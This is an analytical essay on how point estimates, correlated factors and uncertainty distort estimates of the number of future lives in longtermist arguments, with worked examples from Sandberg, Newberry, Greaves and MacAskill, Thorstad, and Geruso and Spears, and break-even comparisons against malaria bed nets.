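Most published estimates of the size of the future multiply point estimates, which give each factor a single value with no range. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, examine how this practice affected answers to a different question with the same mathematical form. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why astronomers see no other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars around which one might have arisen. People usually approach it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.

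Their toy model has nine factors whose product is the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, and the factors are independent. The galaxy has 10^11 stars. With a point estimate of 0.1 for each factor, the calculation is:

- 0.1^9 = 10^-9 civilisations per star
- 10^-9 × 10^11 stars = 100 expected civilisations
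- chance of an empty galaxy = e^-100 ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44

With these point estimates, an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But when Sandberg and his co-authors repeatedly drew each factor at random from its full range, the galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of the draws. The point estimates had understated the chance by more than 42 orders of magnitude. A few low factors are enough to make civilisations rare across the entire galaxy, and using point estimates had unintentionally excluded that possibility.

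The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. Each factor has a mean of 0.1, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, however uncertain they are. The full distribution has a median of only about 9 civilisations, but it includes rare cases in which most of the factors are close to 0.2 and the galaxy has tens of thousands. These cases offset the empty galaxies in the average.

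Multiplying point estimates can therefore give exactly the right mean while badly misstating the chance of a small outcome. The mean will be wrong if the factors depend on each other or if the point estimates are not themselves means. According to a comment on *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people often choose a point estimate for a lognormal quantity by taking the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. This gives the median, which understates the mean. In the five-factor example, multiplying the midpoints would understate the mean by nearly 17 orders of magnitude if there were no upper limit.

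Sandberg and colleagues found the same gap between mean and median with more realistic inputs. They collected dozens of published estimates, drew a value for each factor at random from them, and multiplied the values. The number of civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30 per cent chance of being below one. When they instead used their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of a number below one was 52 per cent. A reader who saw only the means would expect tens of millions of civilisations, even though in the second model humanity is more likely than not to be alone in the galaxy.

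In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the mean of a factor can depend heavily on its upper limit. The paper uses a lognormal distribution for the rate at which life begins, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so the mean rate is about 10^2878 times the median. But the Drake equation uses the fraction of planets on which life appears, which can't exceed 1 and has a mean of 0.5. The paper also limits the lifespan of civilisations to 10^10 years, because a longer one could not have affected how many exist now. Raising that limit to 10^11 years would have made the mean lifespan about nine times as long and the median about three times as long.

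Some factors in estimates of future lives, such as the share of resources spent on minds, cannot exceed 100%. Others, such as the gain from waiting for a colder universe, have only a theoretical maximum that may be far too high. People also use these estimates differently from estimates of the number of alien civilisations. The Fermi paradox is about the chance that the number of civilisations is very small, while arguments about the long-run future mostly rely on the mean number of lives, which is far more sensitive to mistakes in the upper tail.

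The distribution may not be lognormal. A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal, whatever the shapes of the separate factors, but Sandberg and his colleagues multiplied only seven. Their factor for the origin of life was mostly close to 0 or 1, so the product had two peaks. Questions such as whether people ever leave Earth, or whether digital minds can be conscious, would also give estimates of future lives two peaks, so a single bell curve would fit them badly.

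### Risk and the size of the future

Reducing the risk of extinction is worth more if the risk is high, because there is more of it to remove, and if the future would otherwise be long. These two factors are almost certainly dependent, since a world with a high risk of extinction probably has a short future. Estimating them separately and multiplying the results ignores this dependence.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's model of the cost of saving a year of life by preventing biological catastrophes. The model multiplies separate estimates of the number of catastrophes per century, the years of life lost in each, and the fraction that a programme would prevent. Thorstad notes that the first two are strongly inversely correlated, so they have to be estimated together.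 He also says that separate estimates give the right answer only if the product of the three doesn't vary at all. This is stricter than necessary, since independence would be enough, but these factors aren't independent.

The mean of the product of two quantities equals the product of their means plus their covariance, which is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance can matter a lot. Suppose humanity is equally likely to live in a dangerous world, with a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, or a safe one, with a 0.01 per cent risk. If the risk stays constant, the future will last 5 centuries on average in the dangerous world and 10,000 centuries, or a million years, in the safe one.

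| | Risk per century | Average future (centuries) | Risk × future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Safe world | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Average of the two | about 10% | about 5,000 | 1 |

The expected loss from this century's risk is one century of human life in both worlds. Multiplying the average risk by the average future gives about 500 centuries, which overstates the value of removing any given fraction of the risk by a factor of 500. This happens because the calculation combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other, and no world in the example has both.

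Using an average risk can also make the future look too short. Someone who knew only that the risk averages about 10 per cent per century might divide one by that risk and expect humanity to last 10 centuries. The true average is about 5,000 centuries, because the safe world contributes nearly all of it. A heading in the Effective Altruism Forum post applies here, describing point estimates as "fine for multiplication, lossy for division".

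## Are the low estimates really lower bounds?

The lower-bound argument treats a modest figure, such as Bostrom's 10^16 lives or Newberry's 10^14, as the least that the future could hold. But people use "lower bound" for at least three different quantities.

A cautious capacity estimate is the smallest number of lives that a set of resources could plausibly support. The low end of a credible range is the smallest number of future lives that could plausibly occur. A floor on the expected number is the lowest average that a reasonable person could calculate across all possible futures. These three numbers can differ, just as a stadium with at least 50,000 seats might stand empty when a storm cancels a match and draw 20,000 people on average.

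Bostrom's 10^16 is the number of future lives that are possible, but the low end for the number actually lived is close to zero. At a constant extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, there is a 5 per cent chance that humanity dies out within about 23 years, after some 3 billion more births. Even at 1 per cent per century, there is a 5 per cent chance that it lasts no more than about 500 years, or 50 billion more lives at 10 billion per century. Decisions depend on the expected number of lives, so the lower-bound argument needs a lower bound on that number, which an estimate of possible lives can't provide.

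### Newberry's eleven scenarios

Newberry comes closest to estimating an expected number. For each of 11 scenarios, he multiplies a duration by a number of lives per century, then invites readers to supply their own probabilities.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, judged by our own species' age | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Earth, judged by other hominins | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
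| Earth, judged by other mammals | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, judged by mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

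The durations for space settlement are less cautious than they look. For the Solar System, Newberry treats every duration from one million to five billion years as equally likely, which gives an average of about 2.5 billion years and only a 2 per cent chance that a civilisation there dies out within 100 million years. For the Milky Way, the upper limit is ten trillion years, when stars almost stop forming. He then halves the average to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything it reached.

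Every total also assumes that people fill the place to its capacity, and that this takes little time compared with how long humanity lasts. Newberry notes that filling it could still take hundreds of thousands of years.

He does claim that the expected number of lives in the Earth-bound case is at least 100 trillion. His reason is that human-made protection could raise humanity's expected lifespan by much more than human-made dangers could lower it. At worst, the dangers can cut it from a million years to zero, while protection could extend it to the billion years that the biosphere has left. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years adds a million years to the expected lifespan, so anyone who expects less than a million years must think the chance is smaller than that.

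### Why small chances of huge futures dominate the average

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply the same reasoning to population as well as duration. The two philosophers defend the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. They point out that a 50 per cent chance of no future people at all only halves the expected number. Compare this with a 1 per cent chance that humanity grows to a trillion lives per century and lasts 100 million years:

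- 10^10 lives per century × 10^4 centuries = 10^14 lives, the ordinary case
- 10^12 lives per century × 10^6 centuries = 10^18 lives, the larger case
- 1 per cent of 10^18 = 10^16 lives

The small chance makes the expected number about a hundred times larger. Newberry's space scenarios raise it far more. A credence, or degree of belief, of 0.01 per cent that biological people fill the Milky Way adds 10^-4 × 10^36 = 10^32 lives to the expected number. The way one divides the other 99.99 per cent among smaller futures then barely changes the total.

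Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number, so that their argument doesn't rest only on small credences in speculative futures.

| Estimate | Expected lives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10^24 | In their view, the least that any reasonable estimate could be |
| Low | 10^18 | For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System, and no digital minds |
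| Restricted | 10^14 | Newberry's Earth figure, with no chance of anything larger |

The arithmetic is right, but the example compares a moderate credence in an empty future with an extreme credence in a full one. A 99.9999 per cent chance of an empty future would divide the expected number by a million. The disagreement is therefore about how confident anyone can reasonably be that the large futures won't happen. Greaves and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine learning that our civilisation has spread across many solar systems, and to compare that surprise with winning a lottery. This is a good reason not to think settlement is as unlikely as a lottery win, but a weaker reason for any particular credence in the Milky Way row, in which people fill the whole galaxy and stay there for trillions of years.

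The restricted estimate isn't a lower bound either. It cautiously excludes every larger future, but it still depends on the assumption that humanity will last a million years on average. Someone who gives that assumption a 1 per cent chance of being true, and otherwise expects humanity to last a few more centuries, gets an estimate of about 10^12 future lives.

### Two errors that changed no conclusion

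Newberry's table contains the slip mentioned earlier, a Milky Way capacity of 10^25 where his own method gives about 2 × 10^30. Correcting it raises his total for the Milky Way from 10^36 to about 10^41, and the total for the affectable universe, which he calculates from it, from 10^45 to about 10^50. Greaves and MacAskill copy the 10^25 into their own table, so their 0.01 per cent credence should add 10^37 lives rather than 10^32. Thorstad's paper criticising calculations of this kind also repeats the 10^25 figure.

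The other error makes a number too large. To show that even a doubter should expect a vast future, Newberry describes a reader who gives the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and rules out anything beyond it. The reader devotes a trillionth of all resources to digital minds, each of which needs a billionth of the resources of a biological person. The inputs give:

- 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 lives from the Solar System
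- 10^-12 × 10^9 = 10^-3, so digital minds add a tenth of one per cent
- 10^14 lives from Earth, which is negligible beside the rest

The total is about 10^23, but Newberry prints 10^28. The printed figure is ten times what his table gives for a Solar System that biological people are certain to fill. He ran the numbers through a simulation, which may have used different inputs from the printed ones. The billionfold efficiency of digital minds may come from the first error, since it equals the ratio of 10^34 to 10^25 in the Milky Way rows. The ratio is only about 10^4 in the rows for Earth and the Solar System, and correcting the Milky Way figure brings the Milky Way ratio close to that.

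Correcting the errors changes no conclusion in any of these works. A skeptic who expects 10^23 lives has as much reason to care about the long run as one who expects 10^28, which is what the lower-bound argument implies. Because the conclusions don't depend on the exact figure, a mistake can also pass from paper to paper without anyone having a reason to check it. An error of the same size would matter a great deal at the low end of the range, where reducing 10^14 by five orders of magnitude leaves a billion lives, fewer than the number of people alive now.

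### If the risk never falls

Thorstad recalculates the totals with a constant risk of extinction per century. For Bostrom's Earth, which has a billion lives per century, the expected number of lives is a billion times the expected number of centuries humanity completes. At a risk of 20 per cent, the chance of completing the first century is 0.8, the first two 0.64, the first three 0.512, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so the expected number of lives is 4 × 10^9. For any constant risk r, the sum is (1 − r)/r if the time limit is far enough away.

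| Scenario | Original total | Risk of 20% per century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the figure Bostrom offered as conservative falls by more than six orders of magnitude, to about half the present population. It also goes from a hundred times larger than the other Earth scenario to ten times smaller, because his assumption of a longer future no longer outweighs his assumption of fewer people. Under constant risk, the natural limit on duration hardly matters, since humanity almost never reaches it. Thorstad calculates that even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years would require a risk of no more than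 about two in a million per century.

The numbers in the rows for space are still enormous, but only because Thorstad generously spreads the populations evenly over time, as if people had filled the galaxy from the start. If filling the Solar System took a thousand years, humanity would have an 11 per cent chance of surviving that long at a risk of 20 per cent per century, and the expected number of lives would still be about 4 × 10^18. If it took 100,000 years, the chance would be about 10^-97, and the expected number would be practically zero.

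In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (December 2025) uses the faster case to argue that a space civilisation could be worth a great deal even if it was bound to destroy itself after 10,000 years, because it might support vast numbers of digital minds in the meantime. This is correct for that scenario, but it does not provide a lower bound for the modest ones. Without settlement or digital minds, a high constant risk leaves an expected future about as populous as the present.

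### If the population shrinks

In his table, Thorstad still assumes that the population stays constant until the end. Demographers expect it to peak this century and then decline. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws stick figures that each stand for ten billion people, and he calculates that it would take five million figures to represent everyone who could live on Earth over the next 500 million years. Geruso and Spears (2023) reply in *With a Whimper* that if birth rates everywhere settled at the present American level, only three of the five million figures would remain.

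The two economists project births country by country. They follow the United Nations' central projection until 2100 and then move every country gradually towards the same long-run fertility rate. A population replaces itself at roughly 2.05 children per woman, and the American rate was 1.66 in 2020. Each generation is then about 81 per cent as large as the one before:

- 1.66 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.81
- 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 generations' worth of births
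- 135 million births a year × 30 years ≈ 4 billion births in one generation
- 5.3 × 4 billion ≈ 21 billion

The full model has a slower decline at first and gives 26 billion future births. The exact fertility rate makes little difference. Based on the percentages Geruso and Spears report, a rate of 1.8 leaves about 35 billion births and a rate of 1.0 about 19 billion. Since roughly 120 billion people have lived so far, around four-fifths of all births would already have happened.

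The figure has changed little in later versions. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the 26 billion, and Geruso's post *depopulation and longtermism*, which outlines the version of the chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2025, still gives fewer than 30 billion. Geruso and Spears's most recent article, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), concludes that persistent low fertility is "a likely future" and finds that where lifetime births per woman have fallen to a low level, they have not recovered.

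All of these totals are conditional. Spears and colleagues say that they are not predicting the future, only working out what would follow if fertility stayed low. They cite an estimate by two other demographers of a 90 per cent chance that global fertility will still be below replacement in 2300. This leaves a 10 per cent chance that it won't, and that chance is enough to dominate the average. In their model, the population settles at about 8 billion if fertility begins to recover in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if the recovery begins in 2175. Life expectancy in the model rises to 100 years, so 2 billion people make about 2 billion lives per century. If they lasted a million years, a 10 per cent chance of this would be worth:

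- 0.1 × 2 × 10^9 lives per century × 10^4 centuries = 2 × 10^12 lives

That is nearly 80 times the 26 billion. The projections are strong evidence about the most likely number of future lives but much weaker evidence about the expected number.

One could avoid this result by denying that fertility will ever recover. Thorstad considers the objection that groups with large families will come to make up most of the population. A group of a million people with 2.5 children per woman would grow to 8 billion in about 1,400 years if its descendants kept the same fertility rate. He answers that fertility is falling even in the most fertile groups, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size. These are good reasons to doubt a recovery within two or three centuries, but neither they nor anything else in demography is much evidence about the next million years.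 They also don't apply to digital minds, whose numbers wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to have children.

Low fertility and high risk have a larger effect together than either does alone. If the population recovers to 2 billion but faces an extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected future is only four more complete centuries and 8 billion lives, so a 10 per cent chance of recovery adds less than a billion expected lives. Geruso and Spears also suspect that the decline would increase the risk, because a population of a few million, or a few hundred million, could die out in a disaster that a larger one would survive. They don't expect their projection to hold until the last couple has one child.

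### The argument from birth order

Newberry discusses another reason to expect a small future, the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. If your place in the birth order of everyone who will ever live is effectively random, there is a 10 per cent chance that you are in the first tenth. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so you should be 90 per cent confident that fewer than 900 billion are still to come.

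Newberry gives three replies to the Doomsday Argument. First, philosophers disagree about whether its reasoning is valid, and one rival principle cancels its effect. Under that principle, you should reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers, which makes a large population more likely by exactly as much as the Doomsday Argument makes it less likely. Second, the argument at most supplies a starting point, which other evidence should then adjust. Third, taken literally, the argument implies an infinite expected number of people, because the chance that the total exceeds a given multiple of the number of people so far is one divided by that multiple, and a distribution with this shape has an infinite mean.

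The infinite mean disappears once there is an upper limit. If n people have lived so far and the total can't exceed M, the expected total is n × (1 + ln(M/n)), where ln is the natural logarithm. With n at 10^11, the expected number of future lives is:

- about 1.2 × 10^12 if the limit is 10^16
- about 1.1 × 10^13 if the limit is 10^58

The asymmetry argument fails here because the probability of a large future falls as fast as its size grows, so raising the limit by 42 orders of magnitude multiplies the answer by less than ten. Even with Bostrom's largest total as the limit, the answer is below Newberry's supposed minimum of 10^14. His other two replies are better, and few people would accept the Doomsday Argument as their only evidence about the future. But a minimum of 10^14 depends on rejecting that argument or having enough other evidence to outweigh it.

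### Averaging over levels of risk

The main answer to Thorstad's table is that nobody knows the level of risk. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that it is 20 per cent per century and still give a 1 per cent chance to one in a million. For Bostrom's Earth, with a billion lives per century and a limit of 10^7 centuries, the two possibilities contribute:

- 0.99 × 4 centuries × 10^9 = 4 × 10^9 lives
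- 0.01 × 10^6 centuries × 10^9 = 10^13 lives

The low-risk case, though unlikely, contributes about 2,500 times as much as the high-risk case. As in the earlier example of a dangerous and a safe world, nearly all the long futures come from the low-risk case. In the high-risk case, humanity's chance of lasting even 100 centuries is about 2 in 10 billion.

The calculation restores most of what constant risk removed. The result is 10^13, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure. It is proportional to the credence in a risk of one in a million, and falls below 4 × 10^9 when that credence is less than about 1 in 250,000.

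### Does the danger have to be temporary?

The calculation above assumes that the risk is low from today onwards. This view is coherent, and someone who finds the usual estimates of extinction risk alarmist might give it a probability much higher than 1 per cent. But people who think the risk this century is between 10 and 20 per cent, as many who work on existential risk do, can't consistently hold it. For them, the low-risk futures are ones in which the risk is high now and later falls, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis.

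The contribution then depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. The table keeps the 1 per cent credence but adds a period in which the risk is 20 per cent per century before it drops to one in a million.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Contribution to expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^13 |
| 500 years | 0.33 | 3 × 10^12 |
| 2,000 years | 0.01 | 10^11 |
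| 5,000 years | 0.000014 | 10^8 |

The risk also has to fall far and stay low. If it settled at 0.1 per cent instead of one in a million, a credence of 1 per cent would contribute only about 10^10 lives, even with no dangerous period. If one century in a thousand had a risk of 10 per cent, that would raise the average risk to one in 10,000 and reduce the 10^13 lives to 10^11.

Supporters of the hypothesis have reasons for it beyond the large numbers it produces. One is the protection that comes from living on many planets. Another, from the post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, is that some dangers happen only once. If a superintelligent AI is possible, humanity either survives its arrival or doesn't, and a benign one might suppress the other risks. Bentham's Bulldog suggests something similar, with illustrative numbers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable,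 and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else destroys humanity first, the expected value falls by a factor of only 100, which he thinks is trivial beside the largest estimates of the future. He also warns against any argument in which the probability of a large future falls in proportion to its size, because a little doubt about that argument is enough to restore the large expected number.

Thorstad (2025) answered later in December in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to assigning a probability such as 1 per cent to a strong claim without first giving evidence for it. On the version of the time of perils that produces very high values, risk is now 10 to 20 per cent per century, will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. He doesn't think this combination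 obviously deserves a probability of 1 per cent, or even 10^-15. There are countless such claims about the far future, and most are incompatible with each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. His example is the "time of carols", in which someone ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols for ever. He says he might well give it a probability of less than 10^-100.

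The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example of the habit, replied in the comments that he had used 1 per cent only to illustrate how expected value works. He wanted to show that calling the evidence for the hypothesis "inconclusive" isn't enough to dismiss it. He also finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

Yetter-Chappell is right on both points. The claim that a species might one day become very hard to kill is much less arbitrary than a story about carols, and people have proposed several ways it could happen. But the Earth-only calculation requires a credence well above 1 in 250,000 that the danger will end within a few centuries and practically never return. Many people find that credence reasonable, including some who think the hypothesis is probably false. Still, it is a judgement about future institutions and technology,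 and an estimate of Earth's capacity can't replace it.

Thorstad also argues that applying several small credences in a row greatly reduces an estimate. Suppose that Bostrom's 10^16 lives require fertility to recover, the danger to pass within a few centuries, and the safety to last for a billion years, and that someone gives each step a 1 per cent chance if the earlier ones happen. The expected number is then 10^16 × 10^-6 = 10^10, only slightly more than the number of people alive now. The same discounts would reduce 10^36 lives in the Milky Way to 10^30, before any discount for whether people ever leave the Solar System. A defender of the lower-bound argument can therefore still reach a vast expected number after several such discounts, but only by relying on other stars or digital minds, which the argument was meant to avoid.

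## When does the spread change a decision?

Suppose an action raises humanity's probability of surviving a near-term danger by d, and N is the expected number of future lives if humanity survives. The action is worth d × N lives in expectation. It beats a present benefit of B lives when d is greater than B ÷ N, the break-even probability.

This rule assumes the total view, and that lives are worth living and count equally whenever they happen. Under the rule, people who disagree about N should still make the same choice if d is above the break-even probability for every estimate of N that anyone takes seriously, or below it for every one.

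### A benchmark from malaria nets

Greaves and MacAskill base their value of B on insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect children from malaria. They use a 2020 figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell of about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future, though they accept that something more speculative might do better. The table shows 0.025 divided by each of their three estimates of future lives, and by the roughly 30 billion that would remain if fertility stayed low.

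| Expected future lives | Break-even change per $100 | Break-even change per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^-26 | 2.5 × 10^-19 |
| 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^-20 | 2.5 × 10^-13 |
| 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^-16 | 2.5 × 10^-9 (1 in 400 million) |
| 3 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^-13 | 8 × 10^-6 (1 in 120,000) |

The post *A case against strong longtermism* describes this low bar for spending on existential risk as the distinctive feature of strong longtermism.

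Extinction would also kill the 8 billion or so people alive now, and counting only them gives a break-even change of about 3 × 10^-12 per $100. An action with a larger effect than that beats bed nets even if there are no future lives, while one with an effect below 2.5 × 10^-26 does worse than bed nets even if there are 10^24. The spread matters for actions between these two thresholds, which are 14 orders of magnitude apart.

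The cost of saving a life has changed little since 2020. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the nets GiveWell funded in 2022–2024, and between $3,500 and $4,500 for its three other top programmes. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each.

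At $5,500 per life, $100 saves 0.018 lives, and every break-even figure in the table falls by about 27 per cent. At $3,500, they all rise by about 14 per cent. Any single grant is more uncertain. GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentiles for the cost-effectiveness of the grant in Congo differ by about a factor of four. But the three estimates of N differ by ten orders of magnitude, so B is by far the least uncertain quantity in the comparison.

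### Asteroids and pandemics

In the 1990s the American space agency NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for large asteroids that might hit Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had found every asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide across more than 99 per cent of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill estimate what this was worth using inputs from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* Before the survey, the chance of such an asteroid hitting Earth in a given century was about 1 in 1.5 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would remove 5 per cent of that risk, because people could try to deflect the asteroid or store food:

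- 1/1,500,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 ≈ 3.3 × 10^-10
- $71 million = 710,000 × $100
- 3.3 × 10^-10 ÷ 710,000 ≈ 5 × 10^-16 per $100

Further detection can now achieve much less, because the remaining chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Finding any asteroids of this size that the survey missed might cost $1.2 billion. The same method gives about 3 × 10^-19 per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider spending $250 billion on health systems around the world. They assume that this would remove 1 per cent of the risk of extinction from a pandemic, which they put at 1 in 22,000 over the next century. The last column of the table shows how large N has to be for each kind of spending to match bed nets.

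| Spending | Lives per $100 if N is 10^24 | If N is 10^18 | If N is 10^14 | N needed to match bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Health systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |

The completed asteroid survey beats bed nets on all three estimates, so the spread doesn't change the verdict. Further detection beats bed nets on the two larger estimates but falls short by a factor of about 900 on the smallest, so the verdict depends on which estimate is used. It would also fall short on Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives on Earth. Since the survey is already complete, the remaining decision is whether to fund further detection, and that depends on N.

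The survey's advantage on the smallest estimate is also narrow. With a cost of $600 million, which includes more recent spending, and 10^14 future lives, Newberry gets $18,000 per life, so the survey saves less than a quarter as many lives per dollar as bed nets. The lower cost may be fairer, since the survey had already found nearly all of the largest asteroids by 2012, but Newberry warns that the lower figure may omit some costs.

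Newberry puts the cost of further detection at just under $1,800 per life, which would be cheaper than bed nets even with 10^14 future lives. But this calculation leaves out the 1 per cent and 5 per cent factors, so it in effect assumes that every impact by a 10-kilometre asteroid would cause extinction and that advance warning would always prevent it. Including both raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life.

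A government might accept even $3.6 million per life. Newberry notes that public programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million, so a government that counted lives everywhere equally should pay for further detection on any of the three estimates. The spending could be justified even without counting extinction, because asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide could kill billions of people without ending humanity. Newberry puts the remaining risk of such an impact at 1 in 120,000 per century and the expected deaths at 1.9 billion. If warning removed 5 per cent of that risk too, the cost would be about $1.5 million per life. Whether the spread matters therefore depends on what else the money could do, and bed nets are an unusually hard alternative to beat.

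The pandemic case is nearly a tie on the smallest estimate. Spending on health systems saves about 0.018 lives per $100, less than the original 0.025 for bed nets but equal to what $100 buys at $5,500 per life. The tie means little, because the estimates of pandemic risk that Greaves and MacAskill draw on run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the method that gives the highest risk and take the geometric mean of the others, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. As they say, an ordinary average would favour their case more, and an expected value requires one.

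### Choices in which the number cancels out

If two actions both reduce the risk of extinction, the comparison is between d₁ × N and d₂ × N, and N cancels. On the figures above, spending on health systems does about 650 times as much good per dollar as further asteroid detection, whether N is 10^14 or 10^58. Someone who has already decided to spend money on preventing extinction can choose between these options without estimating N.

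*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes a comparison of this kind between planning and research on resilient foods and research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people can. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that digest natural gas, need little or no sunlight, so they could feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked the sun for years. Because the value of the far future is so hard to quantify, the model expresses each loss as a percentage of it and uses the same maximum value on both sides of the comparison.

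The model has two versions, one with inputs from Denkenberger and a survey of researchers, and one with inputs from Sandberg. Sandberg's average inputs for nuclear war show roughly how the calculation works:

- 0.5% chance of full-scale nuclear war per year × 75 years for which the preparations stay useful ≈ 38%
- 38% × 7% of the future's value lost in such a war ≈ 2.6%
- 2.6% × 20% of that loss prevented ≈ 0.5% of the future's value, for about $40 million

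The full model draws each input from a range thousands of times. Averaged over the whole programme, resilient foods came out 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety research in the survey version and 10 times in Sandberg's. The probability that they were more cost-effective was 92 per cent in the survey version and 97 per cent in Sandberg's.

These percentages cover only the uncertainty inside the model, and Denkenberger and colleagues say that doubts about the model itself greatly reduce their confidence. Only 8 of the 32 researchers they contacted answered the survey. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had links to an organisation that works on resilient foods. The AI inputs are also out of date, since the paper's example of increasingly general AI is GPT-3. I would therefore put little weight on the ranking today, but the method is still useful.

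The question that remains after removing N is still hard. On average, survey respondents said a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42 per cent of the future's value, six times Sandberg's figure. For a catastrophe that cut the world's food production by about 10 per cent, the survey's average was 13 per cent and Sandberg's was 0.03 per cent. Knowing N exactly wouldn't settle either disagreement. In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety research with planning for a collapse of industry. They put the probability that the planning was more cost-effective at between 50 and 88 per cent.

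Bed nets may belong in this kind of comparison too. If N is 10^24, the 0.025 lives that $100 of nets saves are worth as much as a change of 2.5 × 10^-26 in humanity's chance of survival. Nets also affect schooling, incomes and politics, and it would be surprising if these effects changed that chance by less than that amount in either direction. If they change it by more, the lives saved now are a minor part of what the nets do, and the choice is again between two values of d. Greaves and MacAskill leave out these long-run effects. They accept that nets could be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely.

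### Delay against risk

In 2003 Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space. Suppose a civilisation would support R lives per year for T years, and a delay of t years shortens that period without changing when it ends:

- lives lost through the delay = R × t
- expected lives gained by raising the chance of survival by d = d × R × T
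- the two are equal when t = d × T

R has cancelled, so only the duration matters, and it makes no difference whether the supercluster would hold 10^23 biological people or 10^38 digital minds. Bostrom took the duration to be billions of years, because that is how long galaxies last, and 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.

| Duration of the future | Delay worth accepting to remove one percentage point of risk |
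|---|---|
| 500 years | 5 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 100 trillion years | 1 trillion years |

Nothing people do now is likely to delay space settlement by more than a few decades. A 30-year delay that removes one percentage point of risk is worthwhile if the future would last more than 3,000 years, so Bostrom's advice to put safety before speed holds for nearly the whole range of estimates. It could fail for the lowest ones. Someone who expects a constant extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, and therefore about 500 more years, shouldn't accept a delay of more than about five years for the same reduction in risk.

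Counting lost galaxies instead of lost time gives a similar answer. At Ord's rate of 0.02 per cent per million years, it would take about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the galaxies. But both calculations depend on the total view. Bostrom points out that someone who cares mainly about people who already exist has a much stronger reason to hurry, because those people may die before the arrival of technology that could help them.

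### When the number doesn't cancel

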